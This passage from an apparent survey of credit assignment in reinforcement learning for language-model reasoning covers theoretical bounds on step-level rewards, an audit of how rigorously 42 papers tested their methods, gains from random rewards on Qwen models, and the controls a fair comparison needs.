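| Jia and colleagues | Each step's share of the total reward | Existing data cover the new policy's states and actions | Nearly as good, up to polynomial factors |
| Chen and colleagues, positive result | The same | One distribution covers all candidate policies | Enough for efficient learning |
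| Chen and colleagues, negative result | The same | The number of states to explore grows exponentially | Can need exponentially more attempts |
| Emadi | Whether a step is correct | An early step's effect fades at a steady rate | Need exponentially many samples to judge early steps |

The hidden-direction problem violates the coverage condition in both positive results, because a data set that covers every direction must be spread over exponentially many of them. Step rewards remove the need for this coverage because they vary smoothly across directions, so the learner can infer the hidden direction from the others.

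Emadi says that long chains fall outside Jia and colleagues' setting because the coverage coefficient C grows exponentially with length. The two results would be compatible even if coverage were good, because Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's expected reward. A learner can estimate expected reward well without knowing whether an early step with a tiny effect was correct.

None of the first three results measures the value of human step labels, which provide new information, such as that step 7 is wrong. When the only reward is a check of the final answer, every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so a complete list of step rewards adds no information to that check.

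In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tries to measure that value for training verifiers. Guo claims that for solutions with n steps, learning from final answers takes about n/log n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. This polynomial gap is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem. In experiments on MATH, the measured ratio was 4.8, close to the predicted 5.4. The theory is less convincing, because the two error bounds in Guo's theorem don't give this ratio by themselves. For a million examples and 20 steps, the bounds differ by a factor of only 1.3.

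### What the published gains prove

The theorems leave room for finer credit to help, so the question becomes how well experiments isolate its effect. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported:

| Item | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| Test of the credit rule's own contribution | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
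| Numerical cost of the credit rule | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Uncertainty from repeated training runs | 10 |
| Uncertainty from repeated testing only | 7 |
| No report of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all 42 papers had a relevant baseline, but fewer than half fully matched the budgets, and fewer than a quarter repeated the training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated it, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. The papers are not a random sample, and a method may still work even if its paper leaves out one of these items. Zhang dropped an earlier table of reported gains because the studies differed too much to rank fairly.

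Comparing credit rules requires repeating the training, because testing a single model many times measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how another training run would turn out. Suppose a new credit rule has no effect, and chance moves each trained model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method, the new rule will appear to lead by at least 2 points about 24 percent of the time. Averaging five runs per method reduces this to 6 percent.

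Small benchmarks also add noise. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems, its score on one attempt per problem has a standard deviation of 9 points. Averaging 32 attempts per problem reduces this to 1.6 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that random seeds, sampling settings, prompt formats and hardware could change reported scores by several points. When the researchers retested published models under standardized conditions, many gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared.

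### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The rewards that worked for Qwen often did not help Llama and OLMo models.

A random reward favors no answer on average, so a plain policy gradient should average zero. The paper attributes the gain to PPO's clipping, which can favor behavior that is already common. One such behavior in this model was reasoning in code, which became more frequent during training and tended to accompany correct answers.

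*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often reproduce the rest word for word. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model consistently, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

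The two explanations are compatible, since training could make a model more likely to use a familiar style that also helps it recall familiar answers. Lv and colleagues' experiments with reversed rewards, described earlier, show a similar difference between Qwen and Llama.

These findings weaken a common kind of evidence for finer credit, though they don't show that rewards are unimportant. Many experiments in this field train Qwen models and test them on MATH or AIME. If random rewards can add 21 points, a new credit rule's lead of 2 or 3 points may come from a different amount of clipping or from more quickly bringing out knowledge the model already had. This can happen even when both methods train the same model.

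### What a convincing comparison needs

Zhang recommends keeping the model, data, optimizer, number of attempts, task version and verifier the same, so that only the credit rule changes. The problems described above and in earlier sections suggest some further controls:

| Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Count all extra continuations, labels and critic training | The new method simply used more computation |
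| Tune both methods at several batch sizes | The baseline had poor settings |
| Give the baseline method the same extra information where possible | The reference answer helped, not the credit rule |
| Shuffle the token credits within each answer | Changing the size of the updates helped, wherever the credit went |
| Repeat the training several times | One method had a lucky run |
| Use several model families and newly written problems | Training brought back memorized answers |
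| Compare credits with sampled continuations | The score improved although the credits were inaccurate |

The shuffled version keeps the same mixture of large and small credits but assigns them to the wrong tokens. If it performs as well as the original, the method's success doesn't depend on finding the important steps. This check matters because adding a simple mask to GRPO closed most of its gap with SPO without measuring the value of any step.

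Reducing gradient updates also doesn't necessarily reduce computation by as much. Zhang cites CARL, an agent method that matched its baseline with 72 percent fewer updates, and points out that it may not have used fewer rollouts. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between sampling more answers and getting better credit from fewer. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares these options, and conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as tasks get longer.

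Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's noise grew with the number of actions in a simulated task, which fits this conjecture. Their comparison of PPO and GRPO is one of the closest to a proper test, but they did not repeat the training runs on the terminal tasks or give both methods the same extra information, which are two of the controls above.
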